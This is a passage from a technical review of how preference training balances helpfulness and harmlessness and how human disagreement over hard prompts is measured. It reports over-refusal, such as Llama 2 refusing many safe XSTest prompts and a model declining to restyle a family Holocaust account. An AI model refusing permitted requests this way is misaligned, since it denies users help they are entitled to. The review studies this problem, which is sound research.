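Here $\hat r$ is the policy's implicit reward, and $\Delta r_2$ is the preferred response's reward on the second objective minus the other response's. The second objective appears only inside $\sigma$, so it can change the gradient's size but not its direction. The lemma is therefore another form of the result that two DPO gradients on a single pair always point in the same or opposite directions. It doesn't prove the published abstract's claim that training on consistent pairs improves every objective, because learning from one pair also changes the model's responses to other prompts.

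The experiment is more informative. Xu and colleagues first used DPO to make a Llama 3 model harmless, then trained copies of it for helpfulness on different parts of UltraFeedback. (An appendix names HelpSteer2 instead, but this experiment's numbers match the UltraFeedback results elsewhere in the paper.) The harmless rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model responded safely, according to a classifier. The helpful win rate is the share of ordinary instructions on which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the original model's.

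| Second-stage training data | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (after harmlessness training) | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96% | 43.35% |

The inconsistent pairs lowered the harmless rate by 47 points, the full dataset lowered it by less, and the consistent pairs didn't lower it at all. This is good evidence that the sign test can find the pairs that reduce harmlessness.

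Training on the inconsistent pairs raised the helpful win rate by 38 points, compared with only 7 for the consistent pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that the consistent subset may have been too small. But the inconsistent subset was also smaller than the full dataset, and it produced the largest gain in helpfulness. Training on a random subset of the same size would have helped separate the effect of consistency from that of quantity.

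The harmlessness scores came from the harmless model's own implicit reward, so the consistent pairs were those on which safety training had already moved the model towards the preferred response. Further training in that direction was unlikely to make it less safe. Many of the inconsistent pairs probably involve no conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because UltraFeedback consists largely of ordinary instructions. A model that has learned to refuse may give any full answer a low harmlessness score.

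### How much consistency adds to new responses

To recover the lost helpfulness, Xu and colleagues built new pairs instead of only deleting old ones. They sampled eight responses per prompt in addition to the original two, discarded every inconsistent pair, and kept the remaining pair with the largest gap in helpfulness. When training on both objectives at once, they kept the pair with the largest gap in average reward instead.

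With two objectives and eight samples, Xu and colleagues found at least one consistent pair for every prompt. This is easy to achieve. Without ties, ten responses contain no consistent pair only if the two objectives rank them in exactly opposite orders. If the rankings are unrelated, the chance of this is one in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million. Even prompt B, the request for a home address, would probably have a consistent pair, such as a polite refusal ranked above a garbled one. A consistent pair therefore doesn't show that a prompt has a response that does well on both objectives.

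The published results make it possible to separate the effect of the consistency rule from the effect of the new responses.

| Training data | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmlessness first, then helpfulness (HelpSteer2)** | | |
| Original pairs | 71.24% | 60.24% |
| New pairs without the consistency rule | 70.00% | 69.56% |
| New pairs with the consistency rule | 84.15% | 62.85% |
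| **Both together (SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback)** | | |
| Original pairs | 56.15% | 71.05% |
| New pairs without the consistency rule | 94.03% | 70.06% |
| New pairs with the consistency rule | 96.34% | 77.01% |

When helpfulness training came second, the consistency rule raised harmlessness by 14 points and lowered helpfulness by 7. When Xu and colleagues trained on both objectives together, the rule improved both. They report an average improvement of 23.07 points over the original data, but choosing new pairs by average reward achieved 18.4 of those points without the rule, so the rule itself added only about 4.7.

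Xu and colleagues also restored some inconsistent pairs, choosing those in which the preferred response scored less than one point below the rejected one. On UltraFeedback, the model had a harmless rate of 84.42% and a helpful win rate of 71.13% without such pairs, 82.11% and 73.04% with 10% of them, and 75.00% and 74.28% with 20%. Harmlessness fell and helpfulness rose as more pairs were restored, which is further evidence that the trade-off comes from these pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that future work might deliberately keep inconsistent pairs for prompts where the objectives explicitly conflict.

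### Keeping the conflicting pairs

Vu and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that a conflicting pair can be worth learning from. Their method, OGC-DPO (objective-conditioned gradient coverage DPO), decides which labels to buy when labels are expensive. In each of six rounds, the policy writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. The method then buys 300 labels, each for one pair on one objective, choosing those with the highest score

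$$u_k = |q - p_k|\;\|\phi\|_{V_k^{-1}}$$

As before, $q$ is the policy's implicit probability that the first response is better. A small model trained on earlier labels estimates $p_k$, the probability that objective $k$ favours the first response. The vector $\phi$ is the direction in which the pair would move the policy, and the matrix $V_k$ records the directions that objective $k$'s earlier labels have covered. A label therefore scores highly if it would correct the policy in a direction those labels have not covered.

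This score favours conflicting pairs because the policy can't agree with both labels. If one objective's estimate is at least $\tfrac12 + \delta$ and the other's is at most $\tfrac12 - \delta$, then for any $q$

$$\max\big\{|q - p_H|,\; |q - p_S|\big\} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,|p_H - p_S| \;\ge\; \delta$$

Suppose the estimates are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The policy must be at least 0.35 away from one of them, and at $q = 0.55$ it is 0.35 away from both. If the objectives agree on a pair, the policy can match both estimates and have nothing left to learn from that pair.

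The inequality guarantees that at least one label would change the policy, but the change may not be useful. At $q = 0.55$, the two expected gradients are equal and opposite, so they cancel when weighted equally. OGC-DPO can avoid this by collecting only one of the two labels for a conflicting pair, so that the pair enters training without conflicting labels.

Vu and colleagues tested three models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. They compared OGC-DPO with a version that excluded conflicting pairs and used the same budget for other pairs. Excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The drop was largest for two models on PKU-SafeRLHF, the only dataset of the three that sets helpfulness against harmlessness, and small on the other two datasets. When they weren't excluded, conflicting pairs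 made up 50–60% of the pairs OGC-DPO chose on PKU-SafeRLHF. Drops in all nine combinations would be unlikely by chance, but the combinations share prompts and reward models, so they aren't independent.

Vu and colleagues conclude that only some conflicts are informative. Their informative examples include the refusal to give out a senator's address, paired with a reply that gives one. In another, from HelpSteer, a user asks for a list of a company's staff with one entry per person. One response follows the format and scores higher on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while the other groups people together and scores higher only on complexity and verbosity. Their uninformative examples are pairs of near-identical refusals, such as two brief replies to a question about emotional manipulation, with margins of about 2 points in one direction and 2.6 in the other.

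People can see this difference by reading the responses, but OGC-DPO's score may not reflect it. For the two refusals to give out the senator's address, the harmlessness margin of 2.69 implies a 94% chance that the label favours the first refusal. If $q = 0.5$ and the estimate is accurate, the gap $|q - p_S|$ is 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.5 that a choice between the address and a refusal would get. Only the novelty factor could then distinguish the two pairs. Vu and colleagues' experiment shows that excluding all conflicts made the results worse, but it doesn't show which conflicts were worth keeping, because they didn't train one model on informative conflicts and another on uninformative ones.

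### Why the results differ

The two experiments used conflicting pairs in different ways and measured different things.

| | Xu and colleagues, first test | Vu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in this stage | Helpfulness only, after harmlessness training | Both objectives in every round |
| Replacement for excluded pairs | None | Other pairs, with the same number of labels |
| Test prompts | Harmful requests for one score, ordinary ones for the other | The same prompts for both scores |
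| Judges | A safety classifier and GPT-4o | The reward models that supplied the labels |
| Result reported | Each objective separately | Average of the objectives |

The order of training probably explains much of the disagreement. In Xu and colleagues' first test, the second stage had only helpfulness labels, so every inconsistent pair trained the model against harmlessness, with no harmlessness labels to counter the effect. When they reversed the order and trained on the original data for harmlessness last, the harmless rate rose from 56.53% to 75.07% and the helpful win rate fell from 72.29% to 62.36%. Vu and colleagues collected labels for both objectives throughout, so the model could learn about either one from a conflicting pair.

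For the test without conflicting pairs, Vu and colleagues report only the average reward, which can rise because one objective gains more than the other loses. Their labels and final scores also came from the same reward models. If those models have a bias that produces false conflicts, learning from the conflicts would raise the final scores without making the trained model better. GPT-4o's judgments support OGC-DPO's advantage over other ways of choosing labels, since it had the highest win rate in six of nine settings, but Vu and colleagues didn't use GPT-4o to test the exclusion of conflicts. Xu and colleagues' judges were independent of the scores that selected the pairs, which makes their result more convincing on this point. But they used separate test prompts for each objective, so their result can't show how the model handles a request that raises both concerns.

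A third experiment showed both effects. Li and colleagues, who counted the conflicting pairs in BeaverTails, trained models on equal-sized datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. As the share rose, the trade-off curve moved inward. With a DPO version of rewarded soups, which averages the parameters of single-objective models, the curve at 90% was close to the untrained model's scores. But a lower share of conflicts also made the curve shorter, so changing the objectives' weights made less difference to the model.

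Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the data had become less varied, but the labels are a simpler explanation. If no pairs conflict, both objectives have the same labels, so the two training runs produce the same model apart from chance, and so does any average of them. If every pair conflicts, the runs push the model in opposite directions, and their average tends to end up near the starting point. Training on a dataset without conflicts can improve a model, but the model can't learn from it what to do differently when a developer cares more about safety.

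Removal has the same weakness on individual prompts. For prompt A, the question about household cleaners, deleting the conflicting pairs leaves only one of six, in which the list of combinations to avoid beats the vague warning, and this is what the model should learn. For prompt B, no pairs are left, so the model's answer depends on what it has learned from other prompts. If those mostly reward answering, it may give out the address. A developer who removes conflicting pairs should check how the model behaves on the prompts that lost all of them. Li and colleagues' remedy, adding new responses that beat both originals, raised average rewards on BeaverTails by 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness, but it works only when such a response exists.

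### Reweighting pairs or correcting the update

MODPO already offers a compromise between removing a pair and keeping it. At the start of training, it scales a pair's gradient by $\sigma\big(\tfrac{w_2}{w_1}\Delta r_2\big)$. With equal weights, this factor is 0.88 for a pair whose preferred response leads by 2 points on the second objective and 0.12 for one whose preferred response trails by 2 points, so the consistent pair counts about seven times as much.

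Xu and colleagues tried MODPO on the unfiltered UltraFeedback pairs after harmlessness training. The harmless rate fell to 42.50%, lower than with plain DPO. But they had put 90% of the weight on helpfulness, which shrinks the two factors in the example to 0.56 and 0.44. The result is therefore evidence against that setting and doesn't show that reweighting fails in general.

Other methods leave the pairs alone and change the update itself, as SafeGrad does by projecting gradients, CAST by selecting attention heads and COVER by raising an objective's weight. Chen and colleagues developed one for DPO called RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives). It starts from the weighted gradient $g_0 = w_H g_H + w_S g_S$ and looks nearby for the direction with the best worst-case improvement, an approach known as conflict-averse gradient descent:

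$$\max_{d}\;\min_{i}\; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

The solution adds to $g_0$ a correction of length $c\,\|g_0\|$ in the direction $p_H g_H + p_S g_S$, where the shares $p_H$ and $p_S$ add up to one. In the PCGrad example, the gradients are $g_H = (2, 0)$ and $g_S = (-1, 1)$. With equal weights, $g_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$, and a small step against it leaves harmlessness unchanged. With $c = 0.4$, the whole correction is along the harmlessness gradient ($p_S = 1$), which gives $(0.3, 0.7)$. A small step against this corrected gradient improves both objectives, though helpfulness improves 40% less than with $g_0$.

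Chen and colleagues found that the correction could go too far towards the objective the developer cares less about. RACO therefore caps each share at that objective's weight. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and their shares are 0.3 and 0.7. The cap reduces the harmlessness share to 0.2, so helpfulness accounts for 60% of the correction instead of 30%. RACO then restores the correction to its full length, so the cap changes nothing when one objective accounts for the whole correction, as in the first example.

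On a single conflicting pair, where PCGrad makes no update, RACO moves the policy in the same direction as the weighted sum, but with a step only $1 - c$ times as long. Any better compromise from RACO must therefore come from combining different pairs.

Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is both Pareto critical and a critical point of the weighted loss. Plain weighted training could in principle stop at the same point, so RACO's advantage must be that it gets there faster or reaches a better critical point. They also prove that, with two objectives, the cap never reduces the guaranteed fall in the weighted loss at each step and sometimes increases it.

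RACO's results are mostly favourable. In a summarization dataset of 92,858 examples, the higher-quality summary was the less concise one 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues kept all of these conflicting pairs, and RACO's trade-off curve was better than those of two competing methods on both models. With 80% of the weight on quality, all three methods improved the quality of Llama's summaries, but only RACO also made them more concise. One competing method was plain loss weighting, which is RACO without the correction, so the comparison tests fairly directly whether the correction helps.

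GPT-5.1, told to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's responses on BeaverTails with those of the same two competitors for four models. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won 53–77% of the comparisons with each competitor. With equal weights, it won 47–71%, and three of the eight results were below half. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 166 prompts, so any result between about 42% and 58% could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also tuned $c$ for each type of model, from 0.4 to 0.8. Earlier studies of multi-task training traced some apparent gains of this kind to better tuning, so the size of RACO's advantage is uncertain.

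### Filtering by gradient agreement

Researchers can also use gradients to choose which pairs to remove. *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models trained in ten languages, where the conflicts are between languages rather than between helpfulness and harmlessness. The model writes four responses to each prompt, scores them itself and pairs the best with the worst. CONGRAD averages the recent gradients for each language, uses PCGrad to remove the parts that conflict and adds the results to get a consensus direction. It then keeps the half of each language's pairs whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity to that direction.

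This test included a random filter, which the first test of reward consistency lacked, and a reversed filter. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the Llama model's answers after five rounds over the original model's.

| Pairs kept | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All | 66.52% |
| Random half | 66.32% |
| Half with the lowest gradient agreement | 64.25% |
| Half with the largest reward margin | 70.64% |
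| Half with the highest gradient agreement | 73.22% |

The filter based on gradient agreement clearly beat a random one, so the cosine must contain some information about which pairs are useful. But choosing the pairs with the largest reward margins worked almost as well, and slightly better in the third and fourth rounds. Both filters may work partly by removing pairs with unreliable labels. A low cosine also doesn't necessarily mean that a pair opposes the consensus, since an unrelated pair has a cosine near zero.

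Some of the discarded pairs were good. In one, the preferred response to a Chinese prompt about a special dinner described a family reunion with dumplings. In another, the preferred response to an English prompt used puns to advertise an ice cream shop. Li and colleagues call the first example valid data, and explain that its gradient pointed away from what the languages had in common. The filter can't distinguish a bad label from a good one that applies only in unusual circumstances.

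This would be a serious drawback for helpfulness and harmlessness, where the unusual cases are often the ones that matter. On a conflicting pair, the two labels produce opposite gradients, so their cosines with any consensus direction have opposite signs. A filter that kept only positive cosines would keep one label and drop the other. For prompt B, it would keep either the refusal or the address, whichever the rest of the training data happened to support.

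## Which prompts people find hard, and how that is measured

The experiments on removing or keeping conflicting pairs didn't measure whether people found it hard to choose between the two responses. Finding out requires evidence that doesn't come from reward scores or gradients. Four kinds are available, but each can have causes other than difficulty.

| Signal | What it records | What else can cause it |
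|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between annotators | Different people label the same item differently | Carelessness, unclear instructions, differences in values |
| Inconsistency or low confidence | One person changes their answer or is unsure | Tiredness, learning during the task, an unclear question |
| Reasoned expert disagreement | Specialists judge differently and can explain why | Different readings of the rating scale |
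| Gaps in a written policy | The rules conflict or don't settle the case | Poor drafting on a matter where people agree |

Unlike the other causes of disagreement, differences in values are not errors. If two informed groups disagree about a prompt because they value privacy differently, the prompt is a hard case, and better instructions won't resolve the disagreement.

### Many raters for one conversation

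Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, too few to distinguish real disagreement from one unusual answer. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. Aroyo and colleagues then dropped 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A second set has 990 conversations with 60–70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

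In the first set, about 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A safety expert's label differed from the majority's on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these the expert had chosen "unsafe". Some of the disagreement between raters may come from the scoring rule, because a single "yes" to any of the 16 questions made the rating "unsafe". If a rater had an independent 2% chance of answering "yes" by mistake on each question, they would rate 28% of safe replies "unsafe".

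In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the DICES ratings to look for causes of disagreement. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicts the rater's labels from features of the conversation, such as whether the model changed the subject. They then compared these rules with rules fitted to the expert labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a reply as unsafe because the user had been offensive. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't make clear whether such replies were acceptable. Ratings also differed between groups. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly steered the conversation towards Mount Everest, millennial raters tended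 to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

These causes are hard to separate. The instructions don't say whether a polite change of subject is good enough, but filling that gap means deciding whose values to follow, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. They also report 123 raters, so they seem to have kept the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped for poor work.

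### Degrees of harm

A yes-or-no label can't distinguish a slight worry from a serious one. For a finer measure, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people in the United States rate the harm of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help trafficking children marked the top. To create the set, the researchers had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to plainly harmful, and then selected 150, mostly from the middle of that range.

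People disagreed most about prompts of medium to high intended harm. One example asks which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. Part of this pattern follows from the scale. The standard deviation can't exceed about 22 points when the average rating is 95, but it can reach 50 when the average is 50.

Raters' backgrounds explained little of their disagreement. Demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. But each person's ratings were fairly predictable. Given 100 of one person's ratings, GPT-5 predicted the rest with an average error of 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 when it was given everyone's average ratings instead. So the differences can't all come from carelessness, although some may come from how people use the scale. Someone who rates every prompt 20 points higher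 than another person does may still agree with them about what a model should do.

PluriHarms and DICES are limited as measures of hard cases because neither study had raters say which response would be best overall. Raters who disagreed about the degree of harm might all have chosen the same response.

### Public input on OpenAI's rules

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses from best to worst for each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI wrote most of the responses to represent different opinions about the ideal answer. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

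Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. However, this figure measures how closely the public agrees with a policy, not how hard people find the prompts. If everyone rejected the Model Spec's answer for the same reason, agreement with it would be low but the prompt would be easy. The rankings themselves are more useful, since researchers can compare participants with each other. The released data also record whether each participant thought the right answer depends on a person's values or culture.

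*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to examine why people prefer different responses. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. The dataset has 986 prompts, with about 15 criteria and 17 participants per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary and another is to include the relevant Islamic context.

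Scores based on these criteria matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs of new responses, but they matched individual choices only a little over 60% of the time. The average can follow a clear pattern even when many individuals disagree with it.

Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unusable criteria, including contradictory ones such as being neutral while also taking a side. Many of these probably came from careless participants. But someone torn between two values might also write contradictory criteria, so cleaning the data can remove signs that people found a prompt hard.

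### When one person is unsure

An even split between raters can mean that two camps are each certain, or that everyone is undecided. To tell these apart, a researcher can ask the same people again. Suppose that rater $i$ would choose "unsafe" with probability $p_i$ each time, and that $\bar p$ is the average over raters. If the answers are independent, then

$$\underbrace{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{two raters differ}} \;-\; \underbrace{\overline{2p_i(1-p_i)}}_{\text{one rater changes answer}} \;=\; 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

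If half the raters always choose "unsafe" and half never do, two raters differ 50% of the time, but nobody changes their answer when asked again. If every rater is undecided, with $p_i = 0.5$, two raters still differ 50% of the time, but each rater changes their own answer 50% of the time.

People who are asked the same question twice may remember their first answer, which makes them look more certain than they are. They may also learn as they label, so a changed answer could mean that they now understand the instructions better. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied this by having annotators label the same texts before and after the main task.

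*(De)Noise* (2024) distinguishes a person's consistency over time from their consistency across similar inputs. A researcher can test the second in one sitting by rewording a prompt, but has to decide which changes shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a person might have good reason to answer differently if the prompt adds that the user is a doctor.

Some tools use inconsistency to rate the annotator instead of the item. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) combines each annotator's agreement with themselves and with others into a reliability score. This is reasonable for finding careless workers, but if the repeated items are hard, it may also give low scores to careful people who reconsider their answers and to people whose unusual values lead them to disagree with the majority.

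### When experts disagree

Experts are less likely to misunderstand the subject, and they can explain their judgments. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute joint practice session. Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings came from differences between the replies.

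In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another cared most about whether the reply would lead the user to seek help, since a cold but safe answer might end the conversation. The third emphasised cultural context and wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI, not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for setting proper boundaries, while the first often gave a 4 because the chatbot had recommended professional help.

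Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. That is plausible, but the rating scale probably contributed to the disagreement. If the scale had specified whether an explicit reminder was necessary, the ratings might have agreed much better, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about whether to require one. The interviews also came after the ratings, and people can't always report accurately how they made a decision.

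*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found much better agreement on a similar subject. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five dimensions, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the psychiatrists. The conversations and scales differed, so neither figure shows how hard the subject is in general.

### When the written policy gives no clear answer

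A prompt can also be hard for someone who has to apply a written policy. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. They collected responses from twelve models, then had three of the twelve, including OpenAI's o3, judge whether the five OpenAI models' responses followed the Model Spec.

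When the five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the judges, by majority vote, flagged all five responses as violations or unclear in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% when the models largely agreed. Some of these cases came from conflicting rules. For example, under the Model Spec, models should assume good intentions but also avoid giving dangerous help. When a request has both innocent and harmful uses, every possible response may break one of these rules.

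The judges agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.42. In one case, a user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge accepted the refusal as in the user's interest, while another thought the user was entitled to have the family's own text rewritten. People might also disagree about this case. But the judges also disagreed about whether an explanation of how banks assess loans needed a disclaimer. Few people would find that case hard, and a clearer rule would settle it.

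### Prompts that are hard only for models

Many models get prompts in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) wrong, but that doesn't necessarily mean people find them hard. *XSTest* contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 clearly unsafe prompts for comparison, often made by changing a few words, such as "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

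Röttger and colleagues chose safe prompts with obvious answers, so refusals of them measure over-caution. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of these prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4%. Annotators agreed on 94–98% of cases when classifying the models' responses as refusals or not, but no separate panel rated how difficult the prompts were.

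### Building a hard-case label

Building a label starts with choosing the responses that people will compare. These should include a full answer, a refusal and the best available compromise, because people who disagree about the first two may all prefer the third. Responses sampled from one model may be too similar to cover this range. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models.

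Each rater then answers four questions:

1. How well does each response serve the user?
2. How much harm could each response do?
3. Which response should the assistant give?
4. How sure are you, and could an informed person reasonably choose differently?

Answers to the third question provide the main label, and the others help explain it. PKU-SafeRLHF can't provide such a label, because its separate labels and its overall judgments cover different comparisons. Dai and colleagues found that people agreed less when asked for a single overall judgment. That disagreement would be useful here, since some of it may come from people weighing helpfulness and harmlessness differently.

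*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) shows one way to keep the first two questions apart, using yes-or-no items for safety and a separate usefulness score from 0 to 3. But raters can still give overlapping answers to separate questions. The psychiatrists' ratings for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so they were probably giving one overall impression twice. Having one group answer the first two questions and another group answer the third would prevent an overall preference from influencing the ratings for helpfulness and harm.

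A simple measure of disagreement is the share of pairs of raters who choose different responses. It needs many raters per prompt. Suppose that 5% of prompts divide the public evenly between two responses and the other 95% divide it 90 to 10. With five raters per prompt, only about 29% of the prompts that split the raters three to two would be evenly divided among the public. With 25 raters per prompt, about 96% of the prompts with at least eight raters in the minority would be evenly divided among the public.

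To check whether the measure is reliable, the researcher splits the raters for each prompt into two random halves, computes the disagreement in each half and correlates the two sets of results across prompts. Each half has only half the raters, so the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full panel from the correlation $r$:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If disagreement scores from two halves of a rating panel correlate at 0.6, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates a reliability of 0.75 for the full panel. Reliability here means that the same prompts would divide a new panel, so it can be high even when agreement between raters is low. But a confusing instruction would also divide a new panel, so the researcher should clarify the wording and repeat the test on the prompts with the most disagreement.

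Comparing groups of raters can show whether their disagreement follows a social division. Suppose two groups of equal size divide 80 to 20 and 20 to 80. The whole panel is evenly split, but two people from the same group differ only 32% of the time, compared with 68% for people from different groups. If each group were evenly split, both rates would be 50%. Such comparisons are unreliable when groups are small. DICES was designed to have equal numbers of raters in twelve combinations of age and ethnicity, so a typical combination had fewer than ten. Randomly reassigning people to groups shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

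Giving almost every item the same score can be a sign of inattention, but the psychiatrist who did so had a clear reason. A safer way to screen out careless raters is to add a few prompts with obvious answers, such as those in XSTest, and exclude people who fail them.

### When opposed judgments leave an easy choice

Everyone can agree that a response is very helpful and plainly harmful and still find the overall choice easy. Suppose people compare a full answer with a refusal by giving helpfulness a weight of $w$ and harmlessness $1-w$. If the full answer leads by $\Delta_H$ on helpfulness and the refusal leads by $\Delta_S$ on harmlessness, people prefer the full answer when

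$$w > \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_H + \Delta_S}$$

For prompt B, the request for a private person's home address, the leads are 7 on helpfulness and 9 on harmlessness, so the threshold is about 0.56. If people's weights are normally distributed around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, fewer than 1% would give out the address. A prompt with the same lead on helpfulness but a lead of only 3 on harmlessness would have a threshold of 0.3. People would split evenly on it, making it much harder than prompt B even though its conflict is smaller.

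Many people probably don't weigh up B at all, because they consider giving out a stranger's address unacceptable however useful it is, and this also makes the choice easy.

In one CoVal prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants opposed helping, even if the advice stayed within the law. Their criteria were less consistent about tone. Stating a clear moral objection and staying neutral and non-judgmental both received positive average ratings.

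## Testing whether measured conflicts match human hard cases

To test a conflict measurement, a researcher can have people judge a set of prompts, score the same prompts with the measurement, and check whether the highest-scoring prompts are the ones people disagree about. No published study seems to do this for gradient cosines, reward covariances or disagreement between helpfulness and harmlessness reward models.

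Researchers have instead compared these measurements with other facts about models. Lu and Jiang compared covariances with changes in test scores. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared the length of the trade-off curve with how often two reward models rank responses the same way. On dialogue, where the reward models systematically disagreed, improving one objective usually made the other worse. On summarization, where their rankings were almost unrelated, the curve was short, and for one pair of objectives it was a single point. Neither comparison shows whether people would find the flagged prompts hard.

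### A protocol

A direct test would have five steps:

1. Collect prompts similar to those the model will receive, with extra borderline ones so that there are enough hard cases to study. The measurement under test must not help to choose them.
2. Collect and fix the human labels before computing any scores. This includes deciding who the raters are, which of them to exclude, and how much disagreement makes a prompt a hard case.
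3. Score every prompt with each measurement, using one named model at one stage of training. Decide in advance how to rank prompts with no usable score, such as those the model always refuses.
4. Score the same prompts with simple baselines, such as a topic classifier, the length of the responses, and a refusal classifier that records how often models refuse.
5. Compare all the rankings with the human labels, on prompts that played no part in setting any cutoff.

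The labels have to come first because reasonable choices about raters can change them considerably. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge each pair of responses, the expert majority and the crowdworker majority picked opposite winners in about one comparison in eleven. Excluding inconsistent raters also changes the labels. In the harm ratings Li and colleagues collected for PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

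An experiment on language models suggests that letting raters answer "it depends" could matter as much. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked each model's values twice, once from abstract questions and once from its choices in concrete dilemmas. For one Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. When the dilemmas allowed them too, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models. People may behave differently, but a researcher who tried several rules for neutral answers could easily find one that made a conflict score look good.

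The baselines matter because how much people will disagree over a text can be partly predicted from its wording. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, predicted the variance of people's ratings of offensive and hateful language from the text alone. The predictions had a moderate positive correlation with the real variance. They were worst for texts on which raters took opposite sides, and often underestimated how opposed the raters were. A conflict score would be most useful if it did better on these texts. Another baseline is to ask a language model what share of people would choose each response. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) evaluates whether the model is less certain where people are more divided, and whether the predicted shares are accurate. A model can do well on the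 first measure and still underestimate disagreement everywhere.

### A worked example

Three statistics cover most of what a researcher needs to know. Precision is the share of the top-ranked prompts that are hard cases. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random hard case scores higher than a random prompt that isn't one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rank correlation uses the full range of human disagreement and doesn't need a cutoff.

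Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts are hard cases and that a conflict score puts 40 of them in its top 100. A random list of 100 would contain about 10, so the score does four times as well as chance. But a topic classifier that only ranks subjects such as medicine and weapons above cookery puts 35 in its top 100. The table gives the AUROC for each ranking if the prompts are in random order within the top 100 and within the other 900.

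| Ranking | Hard cases in top 100 | Compared with chance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Topic classifier | 35 | 3.5 times | 0.64 |
| Conflict score | 40 | 4 times | 0.67 |

The difference of five could easily be luck. Suppose 25 hard cases appear on both lists, 15 only on the conflict score's list, and 10 only on the topic classifier's. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{15+10} = 5$, as large as the difference. With five times as many prompts and the same proportions, the difference would be just over two standard errors. At 25 raters per prompt, that would take 125,000 judgments.

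The 15 cases that only the conflict score finds are the best argument for using it. To check that they aren't a fluke, the researcher can compare prompts on the same topic. They can also fit a model that predicts the human labels from the baselines, then see whether adding the conflict score improves its predictions for new prompts.

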